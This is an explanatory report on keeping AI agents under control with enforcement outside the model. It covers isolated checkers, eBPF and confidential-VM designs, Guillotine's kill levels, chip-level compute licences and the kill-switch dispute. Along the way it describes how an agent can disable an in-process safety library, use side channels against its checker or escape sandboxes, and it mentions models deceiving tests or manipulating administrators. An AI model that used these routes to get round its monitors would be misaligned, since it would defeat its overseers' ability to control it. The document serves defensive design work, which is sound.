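| Missing | 65 |

Most of the missing mechanisms were protections, such as separate levels of privilege, limits on resources, and logs that the program cannot alter. Seven of the 11 intact mechanisms were ordinary functions. Within about three years, the agents had acquired the abilities of an operating system but few of the safeguards that operating systems gained over five decades.

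The counts are a rough guide. Li and colleagues reached 84 of the verdicts by analysing documentation and design, and "missing" means only that they found no equivalent. An agent also may not need every mechanism in a textbook. Their experiments on three widely used coding agents covered 25 mechanisms. The results matched the analysis for 16, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict for two from missing to present but weak.

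A check outside the model protects only the route it covers. Some of the agents' checks belonged to individual tools, so a limit in one tool did not apply to the others. The payment rule has the same weakness if it is built into the agent's payment tool and the agent can also log in to the bank's website. Placing the rule in the payment service itself covers every route through that service. Removing routes also helps. Koch notes that a list of approved vendors is far easier to enforce when the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

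Full coverage is still not enough if the agent can change the check. FORGE's guarantee excludes any policy that permits actions that could compromise the monitor, such as editing its rules. Under such a policy, the monitor could correctly allow the edit and then enforce whatever the agent had written. The running total of payments needs the same protection, since an agent that can reset it can exceed its budget. Protecting the rules and the total from the agent depends largely on where the check runs.

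Software outside the model can give guarantees about an agent's actions that training and prompts cannot, if the check covers every route to the action, the agent cannot tamper with the check, and the rule covers the harm it is meant to prevent. Engineers can test the first two conditions by looking for gaps. The third is harder to test because a rule that misses the harm produces no error. For example, if a payment service limits only the size of each transfer, an agent can make twenty transfers of 499 euros, and the records will show twenty payments that complied with the policy.

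## Running the checker where the agent cannot reach it

An agent can easily disable a rule check that runs inside its own program. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) lists three ways for an agent to get past a safety library loaded into its own process. It can leave out the line that loads the library, replace the checking function with one that approves everything, or wait for the verdict and change it to "allowed". None of these exploits a bug, because the agent shares the library's memory and permissions and can undo anything the library does.

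Designers can run the checker in another process, in the operating system's kernel, in a separate virtual machine or on separate hardware. Each step lets the checker keep working after the agent has taken over more of the system, but an action the checker permits can still be harmful wherever the checker runs.

### Who can change what on a computer

A processor runs programs at different privilege levels. Ordinary applications, including AI agents, run at the lowest level. Each running program is a process with its own memory, which other processes normally can't access. The operating system's kernel runs one level up. It controls access to files and the network, and it can read and change the memory of every process. Many machines also have a hypervisor above the kernel, which divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. Firmware that comes with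 the chip runs at the highest level.

Code at one level can control everything below it. A checker is therefore out of the agent's reach if it runs at a higher level than the agent, or if it runs at the same level and something at a higher level isolates the two. If the agent exploits a bug to move up a level, it may gain control of any checker at or below its new level.

Recent work covers all four locations. *The Unfireable Safety Kernel* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026) puts the checker in a separate process, *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the Linux kernel, and *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) gives it its own virtual machine. All three papers include working software. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes separate processors and switches that physically disconnect the machine, but it is a design without measurements.

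| Where the checker runs | What the agent can take over without stopping the check | What must still work | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate process (built) | Its own process | The machine's operating system, the checkpoints on the agent's route and the operator's keys | 99% of decisions within 497 milliseconds, with 20 requests at a time |
| Operating-system kernel (built) | Every program it runs, including scripts | The Linux kernel and the rules loaded before the agent started | 1.9% to 8.4% more running time |
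| Separate virtual machine (built, on emulated hardware) | Its whole virtual machine, including the kernel | The processor, its firmware and the checker's virtual machine | 7% more time per task; 51% to 70% less data per second between the two machines |
| Separate processors (design) | Everything on its own processor cores | Special chips, the hypervisor, a misbehaviour detector and the physical switches | None available |

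### A separate process

Despite its name, the Unfireable Safety Kernel is an ordinary program, not part of the operating system's kernel. An action has to pass four checkpoints: at the web server, in the application, at the tool call and in the software that contacts the checker. Any of them can refuse it. The agent can send requests to the checker but can't write to its code, settings or memory.

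The design fails closed, so an agent that crashed its checker would only stop itself. If the checker doesn't answer, or its answer has an invalid signature, the checkpoint refuses the action. If the checker can't be reached at startup, the agent doesn't start, and if the checker later becomes unreachable for longer than a set time, the agent has to stop taking consequential actions. Dobrin and Chmiel call this "no kernel, no agent".

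The checker also signs a log entry for every action it allows. The operator signs the log with a second key that the checker doesn't hold, so a compromised checker that approves everything can't produce a log that outsiders would accept. This would expose the compromise but not prevent the actions.

Dobrin and Chmiel tested the design against a self-modifying program built to escape its controls. The program tried to change itself 1,000 times. The checker refused all 704 attempts on the protected core and allowed the 296 harmless changes. With the kill switch on, it refused a further 300 changes of both kinds. However, the developers had anticipated these types of attack, and the test assumed that the attacker couldn't read the operator's signing key. The design also depends on the security of the machine it runs on. An intruder with administrator rights could edit the start-up settings and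 launch the agent without its checker.

The delay depends heavily on load. The 497-millisecond delay in the table comes from a controlled comparison, while on the production machine 99% of decisions took less than 10 milliseconds.

### The operating system's kernel

ActPlane uses eBPF, a facility for loading small programs into a running Linux kernel. A privileged process loads the checking engine and the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can then add stricter rules for itself, but it can't remove or weaken the ones it started with.

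The main benefit of checking in the kernel is that it covers more of what the agent does. A check at the tool call may detect only that the agent is about to run a script, and miss a forbidden command inside it. The kernel handles every file operation, program start and network connection, whichever program requested it. Zheng and colleagues tested several checks on 114 episodes of coding work in which an agent broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations, compared with 34% to 40% for three checks on prompts or tool calls. A language model had written ActPlane's rules, and some of them were too narrow. After the model revised those rules once, detection rose to 95%. A rule that names a particular program still misses a different program that does the same thing.

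ActPlane's "block" rules prevent an operation before it happens. Its "kill" rules stop the program only after the operation, which is too late if the operation sent a message. The kernel that carries out the operation also runs the check, so the agent can't keep working while the check is unreachable, as it could if the check ran in a separate process. But somebody with enough privileges can unload the engine, and Linux will then keep running without the checks.

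Son went further and built an operating system with the checks in its kernel. The fixed checks and the log entry take about 11 microseconds per tool call. A language model in the kernel then judges whether the call is dangerous, which takes about 358 milliseconds, roughly 30,000 times as long. If the model is unavailable, the kernel refuses every tool call. The kernel protects the model from tampering, but the model can still misjudge a call. Son also found that six of the 59 routes from agents to the system still reached resources without a check.

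### A separate confidential virtual machine

A hypervisor can normally read and change the memory of every virtual machine it runs. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor and a small piece of firmware keep the hypervisor and the host's operating system out of the machine's private memory. The host still decides when the machine runs, so it can stop a checker running inside it but can't secretly rewrite the checker.

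Remote attestation lets somebody elsewhere verify which software such a machine started with:

1. The firmware computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads. Changing the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The verifier sends a new random number.
3. The machine returns the fingerprint and the random number, signed with a key that the hardware protects.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The random number shows that the answer isn't a recording of an old one.

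The same method could help verify limits on how companies use AI chips. It shows what software the machine loaded, but it doesn't show whether that software has bugs or whether anyone has taken it over since.

Airlock uses two confidential virtual machines. One holds the agent and its tools, and the other holds the rules, the real passwords and the log. When the agent opens a secure web connection, the following happens:

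1. A small program in the agent's machine passes the request to the checker's machine.
2. The checker compares the destination with the rules.
3. If the rules allow the connection, the checker records it in a ledger on an outside service and waits for a receipt.
4. The checker opens the connection from its own network device. The agent has only fake passwords, which the checker replaces with real ones in approved requests.

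An agent that takes over its entire virtual machine can send any request, but the checker still examines each one because the machine's only network device leads to the checker. Even if the agent found another way onto the network, it wouldn't have the real passwords.

Airlock fails closed for new secure connections, since none opens without a receipt from the ledger. It doesn't wait for receipts before file operations, and sends records of them to the ledger in batches, every two seconds by default. If an attacker also took over the checker's machine, the most recent file records could be lost, but the attacker couldn't alter those already in the ledger.

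Tasks took 85.7 seconds on average without Airlock, 91.4 with it, and 95.0 with the ledger added. The overhead is small partly because the agent spent more than 70% of its time waiting for its language model. If the model took a tenth as long to respond, the same measurements would imply an overhead of about 24% even without the ledger.

No commercial processor supported the necessary Arm features when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work, so they ran Airlock on a circuit board that imitates those features in software. Their tests show that the design works and roughly how much overhead it adds, but not how well a real chip would isolate the two machines from each other.

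### Separate processors and physical disconnection

Two virtual machines on one processor still share parts of the chip, such as the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. By timing its own operations, a program in one machine can sometimes work out what data the other has just used, and from that what the other is doing. This kind of leak is called a side channel. Mickens and colleagues worry that a model could use one to study its checker and find a way to escape.

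In the Guillotine design, the model runs on its own processor cores, and the hypervisor that supervises it runs on others. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory. To use a network or a disk, the model writes a request in a shared area of memory, and the hypervisor examines the request and operates the device itself. The hypervisor can also pause the model's cores, inspect their memory, switch them off, and prevent the model from adding new code while running.

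The design has six levels of isolation. At the first, the model works normally under supervision. The second restricts its inputs and outputs, and the third cuts them off but keeps the power on so that people can examine the model. The fourth switches the machine off and disconnects its network and power cables. The fifth damages the cables so that somebody has to replace them, and the sixth destroys the installation, for example by fire or flooding.

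Seven administrators control the level. Five must agree to loosen it, but three are enough to tighten it. A model that had manipulated four of them could therefore neither free itself nor prevent the other three from shutting it down. The administrators' console and the hypervisor also exchange regular signals, and the machine goes offline if either stops receiving them or if the hypervisor detects a fault in its own software.

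Schneier (2025) writes in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical means of enforcement, a gap that Guillotine is meant to fill. But somebody or something still has to decide when to use the switches, and Mickens and colleagues leave this to the administrators and to a detector whose workings they don't specify. If the detector is a learned classifier, the most physical of the four designs depends partly on a learned guardrail. Disconnecting the model also can't recall anything it has already sent, and is unsafe if the model is running equipment that must not stop.

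### What isolation leaves unprotected

Isolating the checker protects the rule and the log, but doesn't improve the rule. The twenty transfers of 499 euros would still get past a 500-euro limit if the checker ran in a confidential virtual machine, and the log would accurately record each one as permitted.

Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of permitted services from Airlock's guarantees. If the rules let an agent upload work to a code-sharing website, the agent could publish a confidential file there. The ledger would show a connection to an approved address, because it records where connections go rather than everything the agent did. An approved website might also accidentally repeat a real password in its reply, revealing the secret that the checker was hiding from the agent.

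Side channels also remain. An agent that cooperates with the host's operating system could signal to it through the timing of harmless operations. Airlock reduces the opportunities for this but doesn't remove them all.

### How much code has to be right

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Its size matters because each extra line of code is another place for a mistake. Suppose one line in 10,000 contains a flaw that an attacker could use. A checker of 1,800 lines has about an 84% chance of containing no such flaw, while a program of 194,000 lines would contain about 19 such flaws.

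Zheng and colleagues count only ActPlane's engine, which has about 1,800 lines of code, and the main rules as the trusted base. They should also count the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, because their guarantee does not hold if an agent takes over the kernel. Son's kernel is much smaller, at about 194,000 lines, but few other people have had reason to look for its flaws.

Airlock's checker also runs on Linux, but on a separate copy from the agent's. The agent can reach the checker only through one channel for network traffic and one for files, so it cannot reach many of the flaws in the checker's copy. The amount of trusted code that handles data from the agent therefore matters as much as the total amount.

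### Proofs written by an AI

Engineers can prove mathematically that a small program is correct, as developers did for seL4, a deliberately small operating-system kernel. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that proof at 20 person-years, or about 435 lines of code per person per year. At that rate, proving Son's kernel correct would take almost 450 person-years. Mickens and colleagues nevertheless recommend proving Guillotine's hypervisor correct because the stakes are so high.

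Formal verification has since come to take less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026) and include no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

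| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code covered | One kernel of 8,700 lines | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| What the proofs show | The kernel does what its specification requires | The programs finish without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on inputs under 64 megabytes |
| Length of the proofs | 200,000 lines | 180 million lines |
| Who wrote them | Human experts | Claude |

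The two projects proved different things. A checker could approve every request without ever crashing, so it could pass a test of the 2026 kind and still be useless. Ruling out memory errors is valuable because attackers often use them to take over programs, but enforcement code also needs a proof that it refuses what the rules forbid. The October project shows that AI can write proofs on a very large scale, but not that a proof like seL4's now takes little effort.

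A proof of 180 million lines is too long for anyone to read, but nobody has to. In a formal proof, each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a short program called a proof checker can test every step. Checking the steps takes no skill, even though finding them may take a great deal. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. In Sha's sorting example, a simple check likewise made it safe to use a program that nobody could verify.

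People still have to read the statement that was proved, because a proof that a program is safe whenever a condition holds is useless if the condition never holds. When Dobrin and Chmiel proved that the Unfireable Safety Kernel fails closed, they guarded against this by having a program confirm that the dangerous configuration was possible in their mathematical model, so the proof had something to rule out.

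A proof may also cover very little of a system. Dobrin and Chmiel proved that one function in the software that contacts the checker behaves correctly on every input. The function has only twelve input combinations, and an ordinary test tries them all. The proof doesn't show that the rules are right or that every action passes through the checker.

Proofs about software also depend on a model of the machine. Claude's proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and run in a simplified version of Linux. A real chip may have design errors that the model lacks, and radiation can flip a bit in its memory. If the model describes the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, the proofs also can't rule out timing side channels.

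Proving properties of compiled code does remove one assumption, that the compiler is correct. A compiler translates source code into instructions for the processor, and if it makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the program that runs. A proof about the instructions themselves takes the compiler out of the trusted base. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports such a proof for a complete program in x86 instructions. x86 processors are far more common than RISC-V processors but harder to model.

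### Agents that are good at finding flaws

Hardware isolation has flaws too, and the best AI models have become very good at finding flaws. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help, although the institute had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Abdollahi and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that agents escaped from several kinds of software isolation during training. An agent with these skills might find a flaw in a hypervisor, the chip's firmware or the checker itself.

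The test conditions made the attack easier. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, that no security team was watching, and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. In a separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on hard security challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. These limits are a poor guide to next year's models, since no model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

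A company network is a much larger target than an isolated checker. It has many computers, accounts and programs, and an attacker needs only one chain of weaknesses through them. Airlock's checker accepts data from the agent through two channels, and engineers can examine the code behind those channels far more closely than a whole network. The result for networks therefore doesn't show that a model could break out of Airlock, but it is a good reason to test whether one can.

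The same skills also help defenders. *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues that AI could make proofs take little enough effort to end the race to patch each new flaw. This seems realistic for a small checker, since a proof rules out a whole class of flaws however clever the attacker is. But it doesn't rule out flaws in the chip that runs the checker. Guillotine addresses those by sharing less hardware, since a model can't extract information from a cache it doesn't use.

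If an agent breaks through, an outside ledger and a physical switch can still limit the damage. The ledger keeps the records made before the break-in, and the switch disconnects the cables without relying on the software that failed. But somebody has to notice in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run against the simulated network took 5 hours and 18 minutes, so an administrator who read the log once a day could easily have been too late.

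## Enforcement built into AI chips and data centres

The owner of an AI agent can run it without a checker. Some researchers therefore want chipmakers to build enforcement into AI chips, where a data centre's owner couldn't leave it out. Such hardware could limit how much computing goes into a model, where the chips are used and how many of them work together. It couldn't determine whether the resulting model is honest. Most of this hardware exists only as designs.

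### A supervisor beside every chip

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) outlined the idea in a short memo, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, developed it for ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research. The design has four parts:

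- A guarantee processor, which is a small computer beside the AI chip, checks the chip's work against a set of rules.
- An interlock puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data and instructions reach the chip, so that it can hold work back.
- A sealed enclosure protects both from tampering.
- An update procedure lets an agreed group of parties change the rules.

*Part II*, the engineering volume of the same report (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), suggests building the interlock into the network card that connects a chip to the rest of the data centre. Other companies could then supply the interlock without redesigning the chip, much as Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's systems.

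The enclosure could have a fine conducting mesh in its walls. Drilling through the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which a sensor detects. If inspectors only want to verify how a company has used its chips, the enclosure only has to show that somebody opened it. To enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure has to erase the chip's secret keys and destroy the chip, for example by discharging a large capacitor into it. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about detection could break the seal and ignore the limit. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

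A rule change takes effect only if enough parties sign it, such as five out of seven governments. An owner might not install the change, so the chip also needs a new licence every few months. Each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules that the chip may run. Licences can be delivered on a disk or by any other route, so the chips don't need an internet connection.

### One job, from submission to refusal

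Suppose the rules allow clusters of up to 1,000 chips without a licence, and a company with no licence submits a training job for 4,000. Petrie and Aarne describe a protocol in which chips exchange data only in encrypted form. Under it, the job would go as follows:

1. The company's software declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside approval system for permission to send data to the chips on its list, and for their public keys. (Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the device that holds the matching private key can read it.)
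3. The approval system compares the request with the company's licences. For 1,000 chips, it would return the keys and a signed certificate. For 4,000, it refuses.
4. Without a certificate, the guarantee processors don't give one another the keys to their data. Each of the 4,000 chips still works, but they can't train a model together.

If the approval system goes offline, this check blocks new jobs, but jobs that have already started can continue. *Resourced Authority* (2026) applies chip licences to AI agents and separates approval from enforcement in the same way. An online authority issues licences slowly, and the chip enforces them locally without needing to contact the authority.

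The company could resubmit the job as four clusters of 1,000 chips. Each would get approval, and none could read another's data. But the staff could train a model on one cluster for a month, save it, and continue training it on the next. A limit on cluster size doesn't prevent this, so a rule about total computing needs a different mechanism.

### Simpler designs

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working in parallel on simpler measures, such as licences and fixed groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and rates how close each is to use. The ratings in the table are for versions built into the chip, except for the location check. Ansari did not rate power cut-offs.

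| Design | How it enforces a limit | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | The chip falls to 1% of its speed when the licence runs out | Needs research and development | Whoever signs the licences controls the chips |
| Embedded off-switches | Thousands of small circuits each stop part of the chip | Needs research and development | The circuits lie across the chip with no sealed boundary around them |
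| Link limit | Chips outside an approved group can exchange data only slowly | Speculative | New training methods need much less data exchange |
| Location check | The chip has to show that it is near a trusted server | Near-term, using software | Somebody who extracts the chip's key can answer from elsewhere |
| Power cut-off | A switch disconnects a rack or a whole site | Not rated | It also stops permitted work |

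Expiring licences have a commercial precedent in Intel On Demand, which unlocks features of a processor after the customer pays. The embedded off-switch licenses each part of a chip separately, through a circuit with its own usage allowance. The allowance runs down as the chip works, and the circuit stops its part of the chip when the allowance reaches zero. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of these circuits on each chip. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up at most 400 million of the 80 billion transistors on an Nvidia H100, or 0.5%.

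Limits on the speed of links between chips now look less effective than when they were proposed. One proposal would hold traffic outside an approved group of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second, compared with 900 on the H100's fastest links. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulated training across many small sites connected by ordinary internet lines of 100 megabits per second, an eightieth of the proposed limit. The slow connections roughly tripled the cost of a run of 10^25 operations but did not prevent it.

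A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in remote attestation, and times the answer. If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip appear further away than it is, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. The check only shows where a chip is, but *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that new chips should have to prove their location to function, which would turn the check into an off-switch.

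A power cut-off needs no change to the chips, and it is certain to work if it also disconnects the site's batteries and generators. Guillotine includes one among its isolation levels. As in Guillotine, the difficulty is knowing when to use it. Electricity readings can show that a site is doing a great deal of computing, but not whether it is training an AI or running a climate simulation.

### What hardware can measure

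A chip can enforce a rule by itself only if the rule concerns something it can measure.

| Rule | What the hardware measures | What people still have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| These chips stay in approved countries | The time a signed answer takes | The list of countries |
| No more than 1,000 chips work together | Which chips hold the keys to one another's data | The number |
| No model uses more than 10^26 operations | Operations on every chip that contributed | The number, and checks on data from outside |
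| This model runs only on approved chips | Which chips can decrypt the model's weights | The list of chips |
| No model trains by trial and error without approval | Patterns in the computation, which only suggest the answer | A reliable way to recognise such training |
| No model deceives its users | Nothing | A definition of deception and a test for it |

The fifth rule falls in between. Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model could review a chip's logs locally, without revealing them to outsiders. With either method, the limit would depend on a learned guardrail.

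Before a chip can enforce a limit on deception, somebody has to write a test for it. Suppose the test asks a model 1,000 questions about its own actions, the testers know the answers, and the model passes if it answers at least 990 truthfully. A guarantee processor could confirm that the company ran this test on this model and that the model scored 994. It could also stop the training of a model that failed. But a developer might have trained the model to do well on the test, or the model might answer truthfully there and lie elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues call robust evaluation of this kind a very difficult open problem. *Resourced Authority* also limits what the chip decides, and leaves people to judge whether an agent has caused harm.

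### A licence for runs above 10^26 operations

California's SB 53 imposes transparency and reporting duties on companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10^25. Neither law uses hardware to enforce its threshold, and Ansari points out that regulators rely on the companies' self-reported figures. Suppose a future law required a licence to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and chips had to enforce that requirement.

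A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in a large training run, performs

4 × 10^14 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day.

The run therefore takes 10^26 / (3.5 × 10^19), or about 2.9 million chip-days. A single chip would need almost 8,000 years, while 100,000 chips would need 29 days. Each of the 100,000 chips would perform 10^21 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the limit. A chip used for a month to answer customers' questions could have the same count, so a chip's own count is not enough to detect that the run has reached the limit.

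The chips have to combine their counts, and simply adding them up goes wrong. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If B reports a total of 3,000 and A adds this to its own 2,000, A arrives at 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to send a log with the data:

1. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of chips, with an operation count for each.
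2. Whenever its chip sends data, the list goes with it.
3. The receiving guarantee processor compares the two lists and keeps the higher count for each chip.
4. The total for the run is the sum of the counts on the list.

In the example, A's list now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list of a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, much less than the gigabytes that chips exchange during training. When the total approaches 10^26, each guarantee processor checks for a valid licence and stops passing data to its chip if there is none.

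The company could try to reset the count by saving the partly trained model and loading it into a new job as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require either an auditor to vouch for data from outside or a delay before the data can be used. With a three-month delay, a company trying to reach 10^27 in ten separate runs would have to wait nine times, adding more than two years to the computing time.

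The counts are a weak point. They are easiest to get from the AI chip's own performance counters, but engineers designed these for debugging, and software can access them. A guarantee processor that used them would rely on readings from the chip it was meant to limit. Measuring the chip's power consumption separately would be more independent but less exact.

Chips without the device are a bigger gap, since they keep no log. Rahman estimates that a developer could reach 10^26 operations with about $3.8 billion of hardware in 4,706 groups of 16 H100s, each small enough to avoid the strictest proposed registration rule. The resulting model would be only about as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2 × 10^25 operations. If all those chips had guarantee processors, the log would track the data across the internet, and splitting the chips into small groups would no longer evade enforcement.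 But Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in devices would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to replace the others in leading AI development.

The threshold also misses some dangerous work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. No limit on large training runs would prevent someone from doing this to an existing model.

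### Developers, states and models

Most of these limits apply to whoever owns the chips. They can make enforcement independent of the organisation that runs the system, which the checkers in the previous section can't do if the owner can remove them. But rules about computing, location and layout don't stop a licensed cluster from running a model that manipulates its users.

Hardware enforcement mostly constrains models indirectly. For example, a compute limit may prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Encrypting the weights comes closest to a direct constraint. In Petrie and colleagues' design, weights could leave a device only in a form that approved devices can decrypt. If a model copied itself to an outside server, the copy would be useless there, but the original could still do harm through its answers and its tools.

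Licences are also a slow way to stop a model that is already misbehaving, whereas a power switch works at once. If a licence lasts three months, refusing to renew it may have no effect for most of that time.

### The dispute over kill switches

In August 2025 NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, rejected the idea of remote shutdown. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* says that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars depend on NVIDIA's chips, and that these chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". The post called such features "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", as quoted in Briefly's *Nvidia Says AI Chips Don't Have Kill Switch*. It compared them to the Clipper Chip, a device for telecommunications equipment that would have let the US government read encrypted messages.

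Nvidia has a commercial interest here, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off. China's internet regulator had already summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*. Nvidia denied that it did. The security argument is still sound when one key can shut down every chip, since anyone who steals the key gains the same power, but it is much weaker against a location check that disables nothing. The risk of a shutdown also depends on what the chip is doing. A training run can usually resume from a saved copy, but switching off a chip that processes air-traffic radar is unsafe.

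Requiring several signatures reduces the danger from one stolen key or one hostile government, but it also lets a minority block licences. If five of seven governments have to sign each licence, any three can refuse, and every chip then stops when its current licence expires. Petrie and Aarne discuss a fallback that nobody can revoke, which would keep chips running at reduced performance. However, engineers couldn't repair a security flaw in the fallback without the chip owners' cooperation, and if the fallback allowed too much performance, withholding a licence would have little effect.

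Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because many states would not accept that somebody else could switch off their computers. Gomes cites data that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and roughly 15% in China, so most governments would be subject to a system that a few others had designed, and they might suspect that it had a hidden flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every chip, and that the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

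How secure the enclosure must be depends on what it protects. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably break into the best existing enclosures. But to secretly run 10^26 operations in a month, a state would have to tamper with about 100,000 chips without anyone noticing. Ansari argues that, as in nuclear inspections, revealing tampering is a more realistic goal than preventing it entirely. Inspectors who thoroughly examine one in every 1,000 new devices have a 63% chance of examining at least one compromised device if there are 1,000 of them, and a 99% chance if there are 5,000. Stealing a model's weights, however, may require breaking into only one device.

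The costs are still guesses. Petrie and Aarne consider a cost increase of 1% to 2% acceptable in ordinary use and 5% if regulation requires it. They calculate that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fastest links would take about 3% of its computing power. Sealed enclosures also make repairs harder. If one chip in 20 failed each year, a sealed rack of 72 would lose three or four a year, and its owner would have to install spares in advance. The enclosure must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip without giving an attacker a way in.

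### The position in December 2026

The 2024 memo's goal was to have convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures power consumption in fine detail. In April 2026, Ansari still rated on-chip operation counting and hardware off-switches as needing research and development, which on the review's scale means they lack working prototypes.

Manufacturers have already built some of the components for other reasons. Nvidia's H100 has a secret key fixed in the chip at manufacture, starts only with firmware that Nvidia has signed, and can attest to its configuration. These three features support confidential computing. The chip also counts its operations. These features could support a location check fairly soon, but Nvidia did not design them to resist a government that has the chip in its laboratory.

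American legislation concentrates on smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the government one year after enactment to impose the requirement and accepts software, firmware or hardware mechanisms, as well as physical measures such as periodic inspections. A manufacturer might therefore comply without changing its chips. Rehman objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an inspection they expect.

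The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives responding in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is plausible because a location check needs little beyond what the H100 already has.

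On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). By 8 December the House's bill included all three, and Congress was on course to pass them within days (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

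Requiring location verification is very different from requiring limits on training or an off-switch, and other American policy works against such controls. According to Eclypsium's *Technical Blueprint Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure*, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs security agencies to ensure that no company or foreign adversary can disable, without authorisation, a system that soldiers depend on. If military systems use the same chips as commercial data centres, an off-switch would have to exempt military systems or leave the decision to use it to the government.

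## How independent protection is lost in operation

A protection that was independent when engineers installed it can lose that independence without a redesign. Operators may switch it off because it gets in their way. Someone may connect it to a network that could carry an attack, or may give the constrained system the means to change it. Designers assume that none of this happens when they calculate reliability figures.

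### An emergency brake switched off

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added an automated driving system. It also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians with its own radar and camera. But the emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's system was driving.

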